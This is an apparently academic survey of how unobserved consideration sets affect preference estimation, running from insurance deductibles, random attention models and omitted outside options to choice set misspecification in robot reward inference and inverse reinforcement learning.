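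The data cannot rule out errors that favour one particular deductible. An agent may have recommended $200, or households may have misread the price list in a way that made $200 look cheap. The supplement shows that unseen options can be written as a kind of error that lowers the value of an overlooked option to minus infinity. A household that never heard of the $250 deductible can therefore leave the same record as one that misunderstood and dismissed it. The difference may not affect bounds on risk aversion, as long as each household correctly compared at least three deductibles, but it matters a great deal to an insurer deciding whether to mention the $250 deductible more often or to explain it better.

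### What makes the bounds wider

Households may also make small errors in comparing the deductibles they do consider. Barseghyan and colleagues tested this with a mixed logit that allows for both missing options and a random error in the dollar value of each deductible. They set the standard deviation of this error as a percentage of the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles.

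- At 10%, the bounds on the mean of ν hardly change.
- At 25%, the lower bound is smaller but still informative.
- At 50%, the confidence set is large and includes the case in which no household has any aversion to risk.

Errors of half a price step do not seem extreme for someone choosing car insurance. The price difference between the $500 and $1,000 deductibles, for example, averaged $49 a year. The $62 lower bound on the risk premium therefore depends on households comparing prices fairly accurately, though not on which deductibles they noticed.

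In the simulations with 101 deductibles, the width depended on κ and on how choice sets formed. Because the program searched mainly around each confidence set, the number of candidates it tested roughly indicates the set's size.

| What the simulated households considered | κ | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 deductibles | 10 | 32,936 |
| All 101 deductibles | 30 | 18,593 |
| All 101 deductibles | 50 | 11,177 |
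| All 101 deductibles | 70 | 6,640 |
| All 101 deductibles | 90 | 3,667 |
| 30, at random | 30 | 17,784 |
| 30, depending on risk aversion | 30 | 47,030 |
| 30, depending on price | 30 | 72,416 |
| 70, at random | 70 | 6,482 |
| 70, depending on risk aversion | 70 | 6,809 |
| 70, depending on price | 70 | 7,872 |

For the same assumed κ, the program tested about as many candidates when households missed deductibles at random as when they considered every deductible. Missing options alone did little to widen the confidence set. It widened when the analyst assumed a lower κ, or when choice sets were linked to either tastes or prices.

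In the simulations where choice sets were linked to price, each household considered a run of neighbouring deductibles that moved along the scale as the base price rose. As when choice sets were linked to risk aversion, this limited how households could respond to prices, so their choices revealed less about their tastes. The effect was much weaker when each run contained 70 deductibles, because runs that long overlap heavily.

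A similar link could exist in the real data, for example if agents quoted high deductibles mainly to customers with expensive policies. The bounds would still be valid, but those customers' choices would be weaker evidence of their preferences.

The identified set also widens when there are more options and κ stays the same. In simulations of a mixed logit with κ = 5 and errors of 10%, the identified set grew as the number of options rose from 7 to 12 to 17, but it remained informative.

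### Other work on insurance and welfare

Several other studies of insurance choices make stronger assumptions to obtain a single answer. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) does so for property insurance, and *Insurance Choice with Non-Monetary Plan Attributes* does so for American prescription drug plans. Barseghyan and Molinari combine collision cover with comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, fire and storm damage. Comprehensive cover has six deductibles, so households choose among 30 pairs of deductibles. Each household's risk aversion has to explain both of its choices, which gives the analyst more information than collision choices alone.

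For some purposes, an analyst may not need to know preferences. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) study how much money would compensate people for a price change. They prove that demand at suitable prices and incomes determines the whole distribution of these amounts, however tastes and choice sets are related, provided that the price change does not affect which options people consider.

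A simple case with two deductibles shows why. Suppose a tax adds $10 to the premium for the low deductible, and 60% of households have the high one. If the low deductible cost $4 more, 70% would choose the high one. Then 70% of households lose at most $4 from the tax, because they either have the high deductible already or would rather switch than pay $4 more. A household that never considered the high deductible will not switch at any price, so it loses the full $10. It doesn't matter whether a household stays with the low deductible because it likes it or because it knows of no other, since its loss is the same. (If income affects the choice, the analyst has to measure demand with household income raised by the same $4.)

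The insurer's records would not be enough to apply this result to a tax on just one of the five collision deductibles. The analyst would have to know what households choose when one premium rises and the others stay the same, but a higher base price raises all five premiums together.

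## What stronger assumptions about consideration buy

The insurance bounds on risk aversion are wide because they rest on weak assumptions about which deductibles each household considered. Stronger assumptions can narrow them, often to a single value. This section first covers methods that make assumptions about what a choice set contains, then methods that make assumptions about how attention works. Many of these methods also restrict tastes more tightly or need richer data, so they can't all be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

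### Knowing which options people saw

Lu (2022), in *Estimating multinomial choice models with unobserved choice sets*, assumes that the analyst knows, for each consumer, a smallest set of options the consumer certainly considered and a largest set of options the consumer might have considered. Adding options to a choice set cannot raise the probability that an option already in it is the best. The probability that a consumer buys a given option in the smallest set is therefore at least the probability that it is the best in the largest set, and at most the probability that it is the best in the smallest set.

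These are inequalities, like those from a minimum choice set size, but under further conditions they identify the preference distribution exactly. Lu applies them to household purchases of potato chips.

The broadband example shows why it helps to know which options people saw. Suppose every customer saw c2 and c3 but may have missed c1, c4 or both. The 30% who took c1 must then prefer it to c2. If customers differ only in how much they will pay for speed, anyone who prefers c1 to c2 likes c1 best of all, so at least 30% of customers like c1 best. The upper limit is 70%, because everyone who took c2 may have liked c1 best but missed it. This range is narrower than the 0% to 70% found when the company knew only that everyone considered at least three plans, even though some customers may now have considered just two.

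The method fails if someone missed an option in the supposed smallest set. If a tenth of all customers took c1 because they overlooked their favourite, c2, the share who like c1 best could be 20%, a figure the company would wrongly rule out.

### Using past purchases

An analyst who has no such list may be able to build one from past purchases, since people can only buy what is in their choice set at the time. Crawford and colleagues call a collection of observed choices that lies inside the true choice set a *sufficient set*. If a person's choice set stays the same, the sufficient set can include everything they ever buy. If their choice set only grows, the sufficient set can include everything they have bought so far. The analyst can also combine purchases from people who have the same products to choose from.

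The method then relies on the logit model's property that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the choice set. For example, a shopper visits a store twice and buys chocolate bar 1 on one visit and bar 2 on the other. Bar 1 is 10p cheaper on the first visit only. If her choice set did not change, she could have bought the bars in either order. Among shoppers who bought each bar once, the odds of buying bar 1 when it was cheaper are e^b to 1, where b is the weight of a 10p discount. The rest of the choice set cancels out of these odds, as does any general liking for one bar over the other. If 73% of these shoppers bought bar 1 when it was cheaper, b is about 1.

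Guevara pointed out a mistake in the published version of this method. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, explain that they had compared the shopper's purchases with all four possible sequences, including those with two purchases of the same bar. But if the shopper had bought bar 1 twice, the analyst's set would have contained only bar 1. The comparison must leave out any sequence that would have produced a different set. In the example, an analyst who made this mistake and also estimated which bar people like better would estimate b as 2 instead of 1.

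The paper's own simulations showed no such clear bias, and its results for chocolate hardly changed after the correction. Under the assumption that everyone could choose from every bar, a one-standard-deviation increase in advertising raised the value of a bar by an estimated 52.5p. If the assumption is instead that people considered at least the bars they had bought in the past year, the estimate is 25.9p. The difference is large relative to the average price of a bar, which was 58p.

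A shopper who always buys the same bar contributes nothing to these estimates. The method fails if a shop stops stocking a bar that the analyst still counts as available. It also requires choice sets to be unrelated to tastes the analyst can't observe.

In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) drop both the logit and this last requirement. They need at least three purchases by each household from a choice set that does not change. They assume that, among households with the same choice set and observed characteristics, one purchase does not help predict the next. Any remaining link between a household's purchases must then come from its choice set. For example, a household that switches between cereals 1 and 2 probably considers only those two.

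With three purchases per household, the method can distinguish at most as many choice sets as there are options. Four options form 15 possible choice sets, so the analyst must assume that at least 11 never occur, but need not specify which. Longer records relax this limit. With this assumption, the analyst can learn how common each choice set is and what people choose from it, even if tastes and choice sets are related. Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to American purchases of breakfast cereal and found that ignoring differences in choice sets biased the estimated response to prices.

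The model handles lasting tastes poorly. If a household knows every cereal in the shop but likes only two, its purchases look like those of a household that knows only two. An analyst could therefore mistake dislike for ignorance and overestimate the effect of an advertising campaign. Aguiar and Kashaev extend the model to allow some persistence in tastes.

### Watching the menu change

*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) studies how choices change with the *menu*, the set of options available on a particular occasion, for example when a product disappears. It assumes that attention is *monotone*, meaning that if an option outside some consideration set leaves the menu, people become no less likely to consider exactly that set. This is a weak assumption about attention, but the paper also makes a strong one about tastes, that all the choices come from one person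 or from people with the same ranking.

Suppose sales of product a fall when product b disappears. By monotonicity, people are at least as likely as before to consider each set without b, so purchases of a from those sets cannot have fallen. The lost purchases must have come from sets containing both a and b. People chose a from those sets, so they prefer a to b.

Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate this with a shopper who likes c best, then a, then b, and who uses search pages that list different numbers of products.

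| Products on sale | Buys a | Buys b | Buys c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| a and b | 85% | 15% | – |
| a and c | 15% | – | 85% |
| b and c | – | 30% | 70% |

The share of a falls from 50% to 15% when b is removed, which correctly reveals that she prefers a to b. Half of her searches are on a tablet that shows only two products, so removing b makes room for c. Where c belongs in her ranking can't be inferred from the table.

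A more specific model gives a full ranking in this example, but the ranking is wrong. In Brady and Rehbeck's logit attention model, each consideration set has a fixed weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of the available sets. The model fits the table exactly only with the ranking a, b, c, which puts the shopper's favourite last.

Monotone attention can fail too. A website might show only a, as a sponsored alternative, whenever b is in stock, and only c when b has sold out. Sales of a would fall when b sold out, although the shopper never compared the two. If no product loses sales when another disappears, the method reveals nothing about preferences, because the shopper may have considered only what she bought.

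When people's tastes differ, a fall in sales of *a* shows only that some of them prefer *a* to *b*. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) extends the approach to such populations and lets the appeal of each consideration set depend on how a person ranks the options.

### Recovering the chance of noticing each option

Manzini and Mariotti's 2014 model is a special case of monotone attention. In it, each option enters the choice set with its own fixed probability, independently of the others, and everyone has the same ranking. Cattaneo and colleagues write the model so that everyone considers at least one option. The following example instead assumes that people who notice nothing buy nothing, which makes the arithmetic simpler.

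A website sells laptops A, B and C, and its stock varies.

| Laptops in stock | Buy A | Buy B | Buy C | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| A and B | 50% | 30% | – | 20% |
| A and C | 50% | – | 40% | 10% |
| B and C | – | 60% | 32% | 8% |

In this model, a laptop's sales depend only on its own probability of being considered and on those of the laptops people like better. When A sells out, sales of B and C both double. When B sells out, sales of C rise but sales of A do not. When C sells out, sales of A and B stay the same. People must rank A first, B second and C third.

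The probabilities follow from the top down:

- Everyone who notices A buys it, so the probability of noticing A is 50%.
- B sells to people who miss A and notice B. Half of visitors miss A and 30% buy B, so the probability of noticing B is 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.
- C sells to people who miss both A and B, who make up 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of visitors. Since 16% buy C, the probability of noticing C is 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%.

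The row for A and C provides a check. Half of visitors miss A, and 80% of those should buy C, which gives the 40% in the table.

A single row would not have been enough to identify the ranking, because the figures for the full menu also fit the reverse ranking, with consideration probabilities of 16% for C, 36% for B and 93% for A. Only the changes in stock rule that ranking out.

If the website now displayed all three laptops where nobody could miss them, the model predicts that everyone would buy A.

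But suppose that what visitors notice depends on what they like. Half of them rank the laptops A, B, C and always notice A. The other half rank them B, C, A and never notice A, perhaps because they filter out its brand. Everyone notices B with probability 60% and C with probability 80%. The first group buys A whenever it is in stock, and the second group buys B or C as if A did not exist. Every figure in the table stays the same, and so would the figures for menus with a single laptop.

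The analyst would still conclude that all visitors like A best and that half of them overlook it, when in fact half of them like it least. Displaying all three laptops would leave A's share at 50% instead of doubling it, and B would take the rest.

The link between taste and attention hides the error. If the visitors who dislike A had sometimes noticed it, some of them would have bought it because they had no better option. A and B would then each have gained sales when the other sold out, which no single ranking allows.

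### Using responses to prices

In many data sets, prices vary but the menu does not. Abaluck and Adams use prices to detect inattention through an asymmetry in how people switch between products. If everyone considers every product and income does not affect the choice, a £1 rise in the price of product A increases sales of product B by as much as a £1 rise in the price of B would increase sales of A. This symmetry fails when a product's price also affects attention.

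Suppose every household starts with its current energy supplier, and 40% of households compare it with a rival. Half of those switch, so the rival has 20% of the market. Each £1 change in the price gap changes the choice of 5% of the households that compare. If the rival raises its price by £1, the current supplier gains 2% of the market. If the current supplier raises its price by £1, the rival gains the same 2%, plus any households that start comparing because of the increase and then switch. If a further 2% of households start comparing and half of them switch, the rival gains about 3% in total.

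The difference of one percentage point is 5% of the rival's market share, which matches the 5% growth in the fraction of households that compare, from 40% to 42%. To learn that fraction as well as its growth, the analyst needs a price at which the fraction is known, for example one so high that every household compares.

As Aguiar and Kashaev describe it, the approach needs no panel data and no variable that affects attention alone, but it restricts the form of preferences and consideration. They cite work by Allen and Rehbeck showing that Manzini and Mariotti's model and Brady and Rehbeck's need not produce the asymmetry. If 60% of households never look around, whatever the price, both responses in the example are 2%, and comparing them does not reveal the inattention. Households that switch out of anger at a price rise could cause the opposite error, in which inattention is inferred where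 there is none.

Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle combine limited consideration with the *single-crossing property*, the condition from the broadband example that the preference between any two options switches at a single level of taste. In their model, the taste is risk aversion.

With two deductibles, the method is short. Suppose every household considers the low deductible, and each considers the high one with probability φ, whatever its risk aversion. Then

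Pr(high deductible) = φ × F(c),

where c is the level of risk aversion at which a household is indifferent between the two, and F(c) is the share of households below that level. The analyst can calculate c from the prices and the utility function. If cover becomes so expensive that every household would prefer the high deductible, F(c) is 1 and the observed share equals φ. Suppose that share is 80%. At another price, where 40% take the high deductible, F(c) must be one half. Repeating this at every price traces out the whole distribution of risk aversion.

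The result depends on observing such extreme prices. If the highest share in the data is only 60%, φ can be anything from 0.6 to 1.

With more deductibles, a price change can affect several groups of indifferent households at once. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle start at prices where only one of these groups exists, then work through the rest of the distribution step by step. They need to assume very little about how consideration sets form, as long as consideration is unrelated to risk aversion and price.

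If φ can depend on risk aversion in any way, the method fails when one base price moves all the premiums together. The data then reveal only the number of households at each level of risk aversion multiplied by their probability of considering the high deductible. A low product could mean that few such households exist or that many of them overlook the high deductible. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle can still handle some patterns, such as a sudden change in attention at one level of risk aversion, because they assume that the distribution of risk aversion is smooth and can therefore attribute any jump in the product to attention.

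When each option's price varies separately, the model can allow almost any link between attention and taste. If households are indifferent between options 1 and 2, a change in the price of option 2 affects sales of option 1. When option 3 is worse than both, this effect does not depend on whether households consider option 3. When option 3 is better than both, only households that do not consider it respond to the price change. Comparing the two responses shows how many households at that level of risk aversion consider option 3.

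In data on car and home insurance, the version in which each option enters the consideration set independently fitted households' choices better than a mixed logit. According to the estimates, households consider low cover more often than high cover. When the probability of considering an option could vary with risk aversion, risk-neutral households considered each safer option 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households.

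### Options missing from the data

All these methods assume that the data list every option separately, but often the data do not. For example, bus and train companies know how many people they carry, but perhaps nobody has counted how many walk and how many drive. Researchers usually combine such alternatives into one *outside option*.

Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, show that merging alternatives into one category discards information. Suppose 40% of commuters take the bus or train, so 60% walk or drive. Where driving is impossible, 25% of similar commuters walk. If everyone picks their favourite from the options available, being able to drive cannot make more people walk. So where both are possible, at most 25% walk and at least 35% drive. An analyst who merged walking and driving from the start would miss these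 limits.

Kono and colleagues derive a complete list of inequalities that the observed shares must satisfy, with none redundant. They treat rankings as flows through a network, which also lets them efficiently compute the tightest bounds on the missing shares. Some of the inequalities were already known from the case with no missing data. The new ones restrict how the shares of different groups of rankings balance against each other, and the outside-option approach ignores them.

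Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2025), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, consider the harder case in which the contents of a category vary from person to person and the analyst doesn't know them. In their example, the outside option to 25 breakfast cereals consists of omelettes and pancakes, and a shortage of eggs makes omelettes unavailable in some places. They prove that a random utility model then implies little: menus without combined categories must fit an ordinary random utility model, and adding a combined category to such a menu cannot raise the share of anything already on it.

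The usual practice of giving the outside option a fixed place in each person's ranking requires much stronger assumptions. Liao and colleagues identify two conditions, either of which justifies it. The first is that nobody ranks a cereal between omelettes and pancakes, and the second is that the mix of available breakfasts does not change with the menu.

Without either condition, estimates can rank products in the wrong order, as happened in some of their simulations. Suppose a logit gives cereal X a weight of 2 and cereal Y a weight of 1, and each option's share is its weight divided by the total. One town sells X, and its other breakfasts have a combined weight of 3. Another town sells Y and has no eggs, so its other breakfasts have a combined weight of 1. X gets 40% of its market and Y gets 50%. An analyst who treats "other breakfasts" as the same option in both towns will conclude that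 people prefer Y.

### Precise answers or credible ones

Supporters of point identification argue mainly that it is useful in practice, since a shop has to order a definite number of laptops and a regulator may need a single figure for what a policy is worth to consumers. Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano (2023), in *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets*, report better long-term and warehouse-level sales forecasts from models in which customers first form a consideration set and then choose from it. On online platforms, where customers usually consider only a few of the listings, these models did significantly better than standard ones.

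Crawford and colleagues add that some questions require a model of how choice sets form. A reform that gives patients a wider choice of hospitals works by changing which hospitals they consider. Predicting its effect requires knowing which hospitals patients would consider after the reform, and bounds on preferences alone are not enough to determine that.

Supporters of bounds reply that the data often can't be used to test the assumptions that produce the precision. Molinari distinguishes between assumptions based on economic theory or knowledge of how the data arose and assumptions that researchers make to keep a problem manageable or to get a precise answer. She cites a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing a model because it identifies the quantity of interest. In the insurance data, two models of consideration gave narrow ranges almost $100 apart for the same risk premium.

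Accurate forecasts are strong evidence for a model only while attention keeps working as it did in the data. Both models of the laptop sales predict the effect of any change in stock equally well, so a shop that only wants to know what to stock can use either. But they differ in what they predict if the website changes what visitors notice, and in what they imply about welfare, and past sales cannot show which is right. With all three laptops in stock, one model implies that half of the visitors would gain from noticing A, while the other implies that only 4% would, because everyone else who misses A already buys a laptop they like better.

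Bounds can be too wide to guide a decision, and they also rest on assumptions. For example, the choice data cannot confirm that everyone considered at least three deductibles. Some stronger assumptions can be tested, and the insurance data contradict the model in which all choice sets of a given size are equally likely.

Molinari recommends starting with what can be learned from the data alone, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the answer. This may eventually produce a single value, but that is not the goal. Sensitivity analysis instead starts from a model that gives a single answer and relaxes its most doubtful assumptions. With either approach, readers can see how much precision each assumption adds.

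### Measuring what people considered

Better data can replace some of these assumptions. Crawford and colleagues note that researchers can ask people which options they considered or to rank the options. Eye tracking does not depend on people's memory, and Cattaneo and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Reutskaja and others that combined it with data on choices and found evidence against full attention. But people may look at an option without comparing it with anything.

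Browsing records suit Lu's method. The laptops whose pages a visitor opened could serve as the smallest choice set, and all the laptops that appeared on the visitor's screen as the largest. Those limits would be wrong if the visitor opened some pages by accident or knew of other laptops from elsewhere.

Even when a survey presents its own list of products, the researcher may not know respondents' full choice sets. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* points out that respondents may still have in mind real products that the survey leaves out. This is most likely when they can answer that they would buy none of the products listed.

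Even a perfect record of what each visitor noticed would not distinguish between the two accounts of the laptop sales, because in both, half of the visitors notice A and buy it, and the other half never notice it. The record would show who missed A but not whether they would have liked it. To find that out, the website would have to show A prominently to a random selection of visitors and measure how much more often they bought it than other visitors did.

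## Reward learning that assumes the wrong set of options

Engineers who build robots also try to infer what people want from how they behave, because specifying a machine's goal by hand is difficult and error-prone. *Reward inference* estimates a person's *reward function*, which assigns a number to each possible behaviour, much as a utility function does. When the person acts step by step, as a driver does, the method is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and the sequence of steps is called a *trajectory*.

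*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) brought many kinds of feedback into one framework. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and links each option to something the robot could do. For example, if a person switches the robot off, it stops where it is, and if they leave it alone, it finishes what it was doing. Switching it off is therefore evidence that stopping was better.

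| Feedback | Assumed set of options |
|---|---|
| Picking the better of two behaviours | The two behaviours shown |
| Demonstrating a task | Every possible trajectory |
| Pushing a robot arm | Every push the person could have given |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing |
| Giving an instruction | Every instruction that fits the setting |
| Leaving a room in some state | Every state the room could have been in |

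In the first row, the person sees both options, so the designer knows the set. For most other kinds of feedback, the designer has to guess the set. A robot could hardly learn from demonstrations without this guess, since nobody can list every trajectory for the person to choose from. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may worsen the estimate of the reward.

The meaning of feedback can depend on which options the robot assumes the person had. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said "Stay where you are". A robot that takes this alternative into account will therefore move. This reasoning fails if the person did not know that the robot understood "Stay where you are".

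### How the assumed set enters the calculation

In this framework, people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they usually choose good options but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of choosing option c from the set C is

Pr(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), summed over all options c′ in C.

Here r is the reward function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. This is the logit formula. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the logit's random terms lead to the same kind of rule for sequential choices.

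The robot starts with a probability for each reward function it allows for. After each choice, it multiplies each probability by the formula's value for that reward function, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The numerator depends only on the chosen option, so the assumed set matters only through the denominator. Adding an option increases the denominator, especially for reward functions that assign the new option a high reward. The robot therefore treats the option as one the person rejected, and lowers the probability of any reward function under which rejecting it would have been a mistake.

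Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, plainer packet that contains more. A version with three packets shows how one unseen option can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose the shopper cares either about the quantity of peanuts or about the packaging, with these rewards:

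| Packet | Reward if quantity matters | Reward if packaging matters |
|---|---|---|
| Small, very flashy | 0 | 2 |
| Medium, flashy | 2 | 1 |
| Large, plain | 4 | 0 |

The shopper notices only the small and medium packets and buys the medium one. The robot initially gives each explanation a probability of 50%, and β is 1.

| Assumed set | Chance of buying medium if quantity matters | Chance of buying medium if packaging matters | Robot's probability that quantity matters |
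|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 88% | 27% | 77% |
| All three | 12% | 24% | 32% |

For the same purchase, adding the large packet raises the denominator from 8.4 to 63.0 if quantity matters, but only from 10.1 to 11.1 if packaging matters.

More purchases make the error worse. If the shopper buys the medium packet ten times, a robot that assumes the correct set of options becomes almost certain that quantity matters. A robot that assumes all three packets were available puts the probability that quantity matters at less than 0.1%.

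If the model assumed that shoppers never make mistakes, the error would be easier to spot. The medium packet is not the best of the three under either reward function, so buying it would contradict both. The Boltzmann model gives every choice some probability, so the robot can treat the purchase as a random mistake.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues introduced the term *choice set misspecification* for a difference between the person's choice set and the one the robot assumes. If the person picks something outside the assumed set, the robot can detect the problem and switch to a safe default, so they studied only cases where the person's choice is in both sets.

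They classify these cases by whether the assumed set leaves out some of the person's options, adds options the person did not have, or does both. They also classify them by whether the person could choose the option in the two sets combined that is best under the person's true reward function. The shopper's case belongs to class B2, because the robot added the large packet, which was the best of the three for someone who cares about quantity.

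They compared the classes in simulations on four *gridworlds*, simple maps of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in one corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Some squares contain lava, in varying amounts. The reward depends on the lava the robot touches, the number of steps it takes and whether it reaches the goal. Reaching the goal is always worth 2, and the robot has to learn the weights of the other two factors.

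For each map, they listed every trajectory that was best under at least one possible reward function. They then drew six random pairs of sets from this list for each class, giving 24 cases per class. In each case, a simulated person demonstrated the best trajectory in their own set, and the robot used the Boltzmann formula with the assumed set.

*Regret* measures the harm from assuming the wrong set. It is the reward the robot would have earned after the same demonstration if it had known the right set, minus the reward it actually earned. Regret can therefore be negative, since a wrong assumption sometimes moves the estimate closer to the truth by chance.

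| Class | What the assumed set does | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set often didn't make the robot's behaviour any worse. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad cases. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half of the total for all 24 cases. The simulations show that B3 can lead to very high regret, but 24 cases are too few to show how often.

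The sets in these simulations were random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tested one plausible human bias in a fifth gridworld. To many people, the word "goal" suggests the end of a task, so the simulated person considered only trajectories that ended at the goal. This ruled out a trajectory that avoided the lava altogether, so the person demonstrated a long route to the goal that touched lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the lava-free trajectory. Its estimate of the reward was badly wrong, and the regret was 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal. The robot was also less certain of its estimate than it would have been with the right set.

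### When the errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are exactly symmetric. Swapping the person's set with the assumed set turns a case of A1 into a case of A2, and a loss into an equal gain.

Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped, and if the person would choose the same option from either set.

To see why, call the two sets X and Y, and let c be the option the person would choose from either. Write R(X, c) for the true reward the robot earns if it sees c and assumes X. If the person's set is X and the robot assumes Y, regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). If the person's set is Y and the robot assumes X, regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c). These regrets add up to zero, and the two cases are equally likely.

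The proof requires c to be the same in both situations. This holds in classes A1, A2 and A3, where the best option is in both sets and the simulated person always picks it. It fails in B2 and B3. For example, a shopper who cares about quantity buys the medium packet if they don't notice the large one, but would most likely buy the large one if they were choosing from the set the robot assumes.

The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about limited attention, which matters most when people miss something they would have preferred. The other condition is also doubtful in practice. A designer who assumes that people consider everything will often add options people missed but never leave out options they considered, so the two kinds of error will not balance. Even when both conditions hold, only the average is zero, and a robot in a particular home could still do badly.

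### How a robot can learn the opposite

The worst errors occur when the person chooses the worst option in the assumed set. The robot then infers that the person wants whatever makes that option worse than the others.

This can happen only in B3. In classes A1, A2 and A3, the person chooses the best option of all. In B2, the assumed set includes everything the person rejected, so it contains at least one option worse than the chosen one, provided the person had more than one option. In B3, the assumed set may leave out all the rejected options and add only better ones.

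One of the examples shows how B2 and B3 differ. A person who dislikes both lava and long routes has two poor routes to choose from and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. In B2, the assumed set contains both poor routes and some shorter ones. The robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but also infers that the person likes long routes, because the set includes shorter routes with the same amount of lava as the demonstrated one. In B3, the demonstrated route is the longest in the assumed set and has the most lava, so the robot wrongly infers that the person likes both lava and long routes.

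The same thing happens with the peanuts. If the robot assumes that the shopper chose between only the medium and large packets, its probability that quantity matters falls to 14%, compared with 32% when it assumed all three. Leaving out the small packet removes some evidence that the shopper cares about quantity.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should therefore err towards a large assumed set, which makes B3 less likely. But a large set does not prevent B2, which reversed the robot's conclusion about the shopper. They also suggest that a robot could check with the person when a choice looks unrealistic for the assumed set.

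### What general theorems say about missing options

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked more generally how far people's behaviour can depart from a robot's model before the robot learns the wrong reward function. They assumed the robot has unlimited data and so knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each situation.

A theorem guarantees that a robot using the Boltzmann model will learn a reward function whose best behaviour is correct if people take the best actions most often in every situation. If people do not, there is no such guarantee. The theorem takes the available actions as fixed and known, so it does not deal with option sets directly. But it still applies to people who overlook some of their options, because overlooking an option changes how often they take it.

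Suppose a person ranks three routes in the order A, B, C, and always takes the best route they notice. They notice A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and C every time. They then take A on 60% of trips, B on 8% and C on 32%. The robot correctly concludes that A is best. If the person noticed A only 30% of the time, they would take C on 56% of trips, and the robot would conclude that C is best.

Even in the first case, the robot ranks B and C in the wrong order, so if A closes, it will choose C, although the person prefers B. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model guarantees the right ordering of all possible behaviours only if people are Boltzmann-rational, though the guarantee holds even if the robot has the wrong value of β. A model that assumes people always choose optimally has no such guarantee if it is misspecified in any way.

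*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors can be, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when both rank all behaviours the same way, to 1. If the robot is even slightly wrong about either where actions lead or how much less the person values later rewards, no error limit below 0.5 holds for every reward function. Skalse and Abate regard 0.5 as very large.

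A robot can be wrong about which options a person had because it is wrong about where actions lead. If its map shows a locked door as open, the robot wrongly predicts that a person could walk through it. It may then conclude that a person who took the long way round wanted a longer walk. If the door was open but the person had never noticed it, the error is in the robot's model of the person rather than its map.

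These worst-case results show that a small mistake can cause a large error for some reward functions, but not that it usually does. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible reward functions may remove some of the worst cases. Their framework covers every kind of misspecification but has no separate theorem on option sets. They instead cite Freedman and colleagues' finding that misspecifying the option set sometimes has catastrophic effects.

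A robot might instead learn how people choose, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it generally cannot infer both this and the reward function from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by using supervised learning to predict rewards directly from behaviour, even when far from optimal. In principle, such a model could allow for overlooked options, provided that people in the training examples overlooked them in similar ways.

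### Estimating which options were available

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* estimates which options the person had. Most methods assume the reward function is known and infer hidden *constraints*, which are states or actions the person had to avoid. In the peanut example, this would mean knowing that the shopper cares about quantity and inferring that the large packet was not an option.

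*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses the same formula but treats the set of options as the unknown. The demonstrations and the reward function are given, so the numerator is fixed. The method therefore looks for constraints that make the denominator as small as possible without ruling out anything people did. These constraints rule out the options that people would have been most likely to choose if they could.

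For the shopper, ruling out the large packet raises the probability of the purchase from 12% to 88%. Ruling out the small packet as well raises it to 100%. If this probability were the only criterion, the method would always rule out everything that nobody chose. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm instead adds constraints one at a time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as balancing the gain in probability against the number of constraints.

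Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of people walking. They first estimated the reward function from people crossing an empty space, then used later recordings to infer where an obstacle was. Treating the reward function as known is more reasonable here, because the first recordings show how people behave when nothing is in their way.

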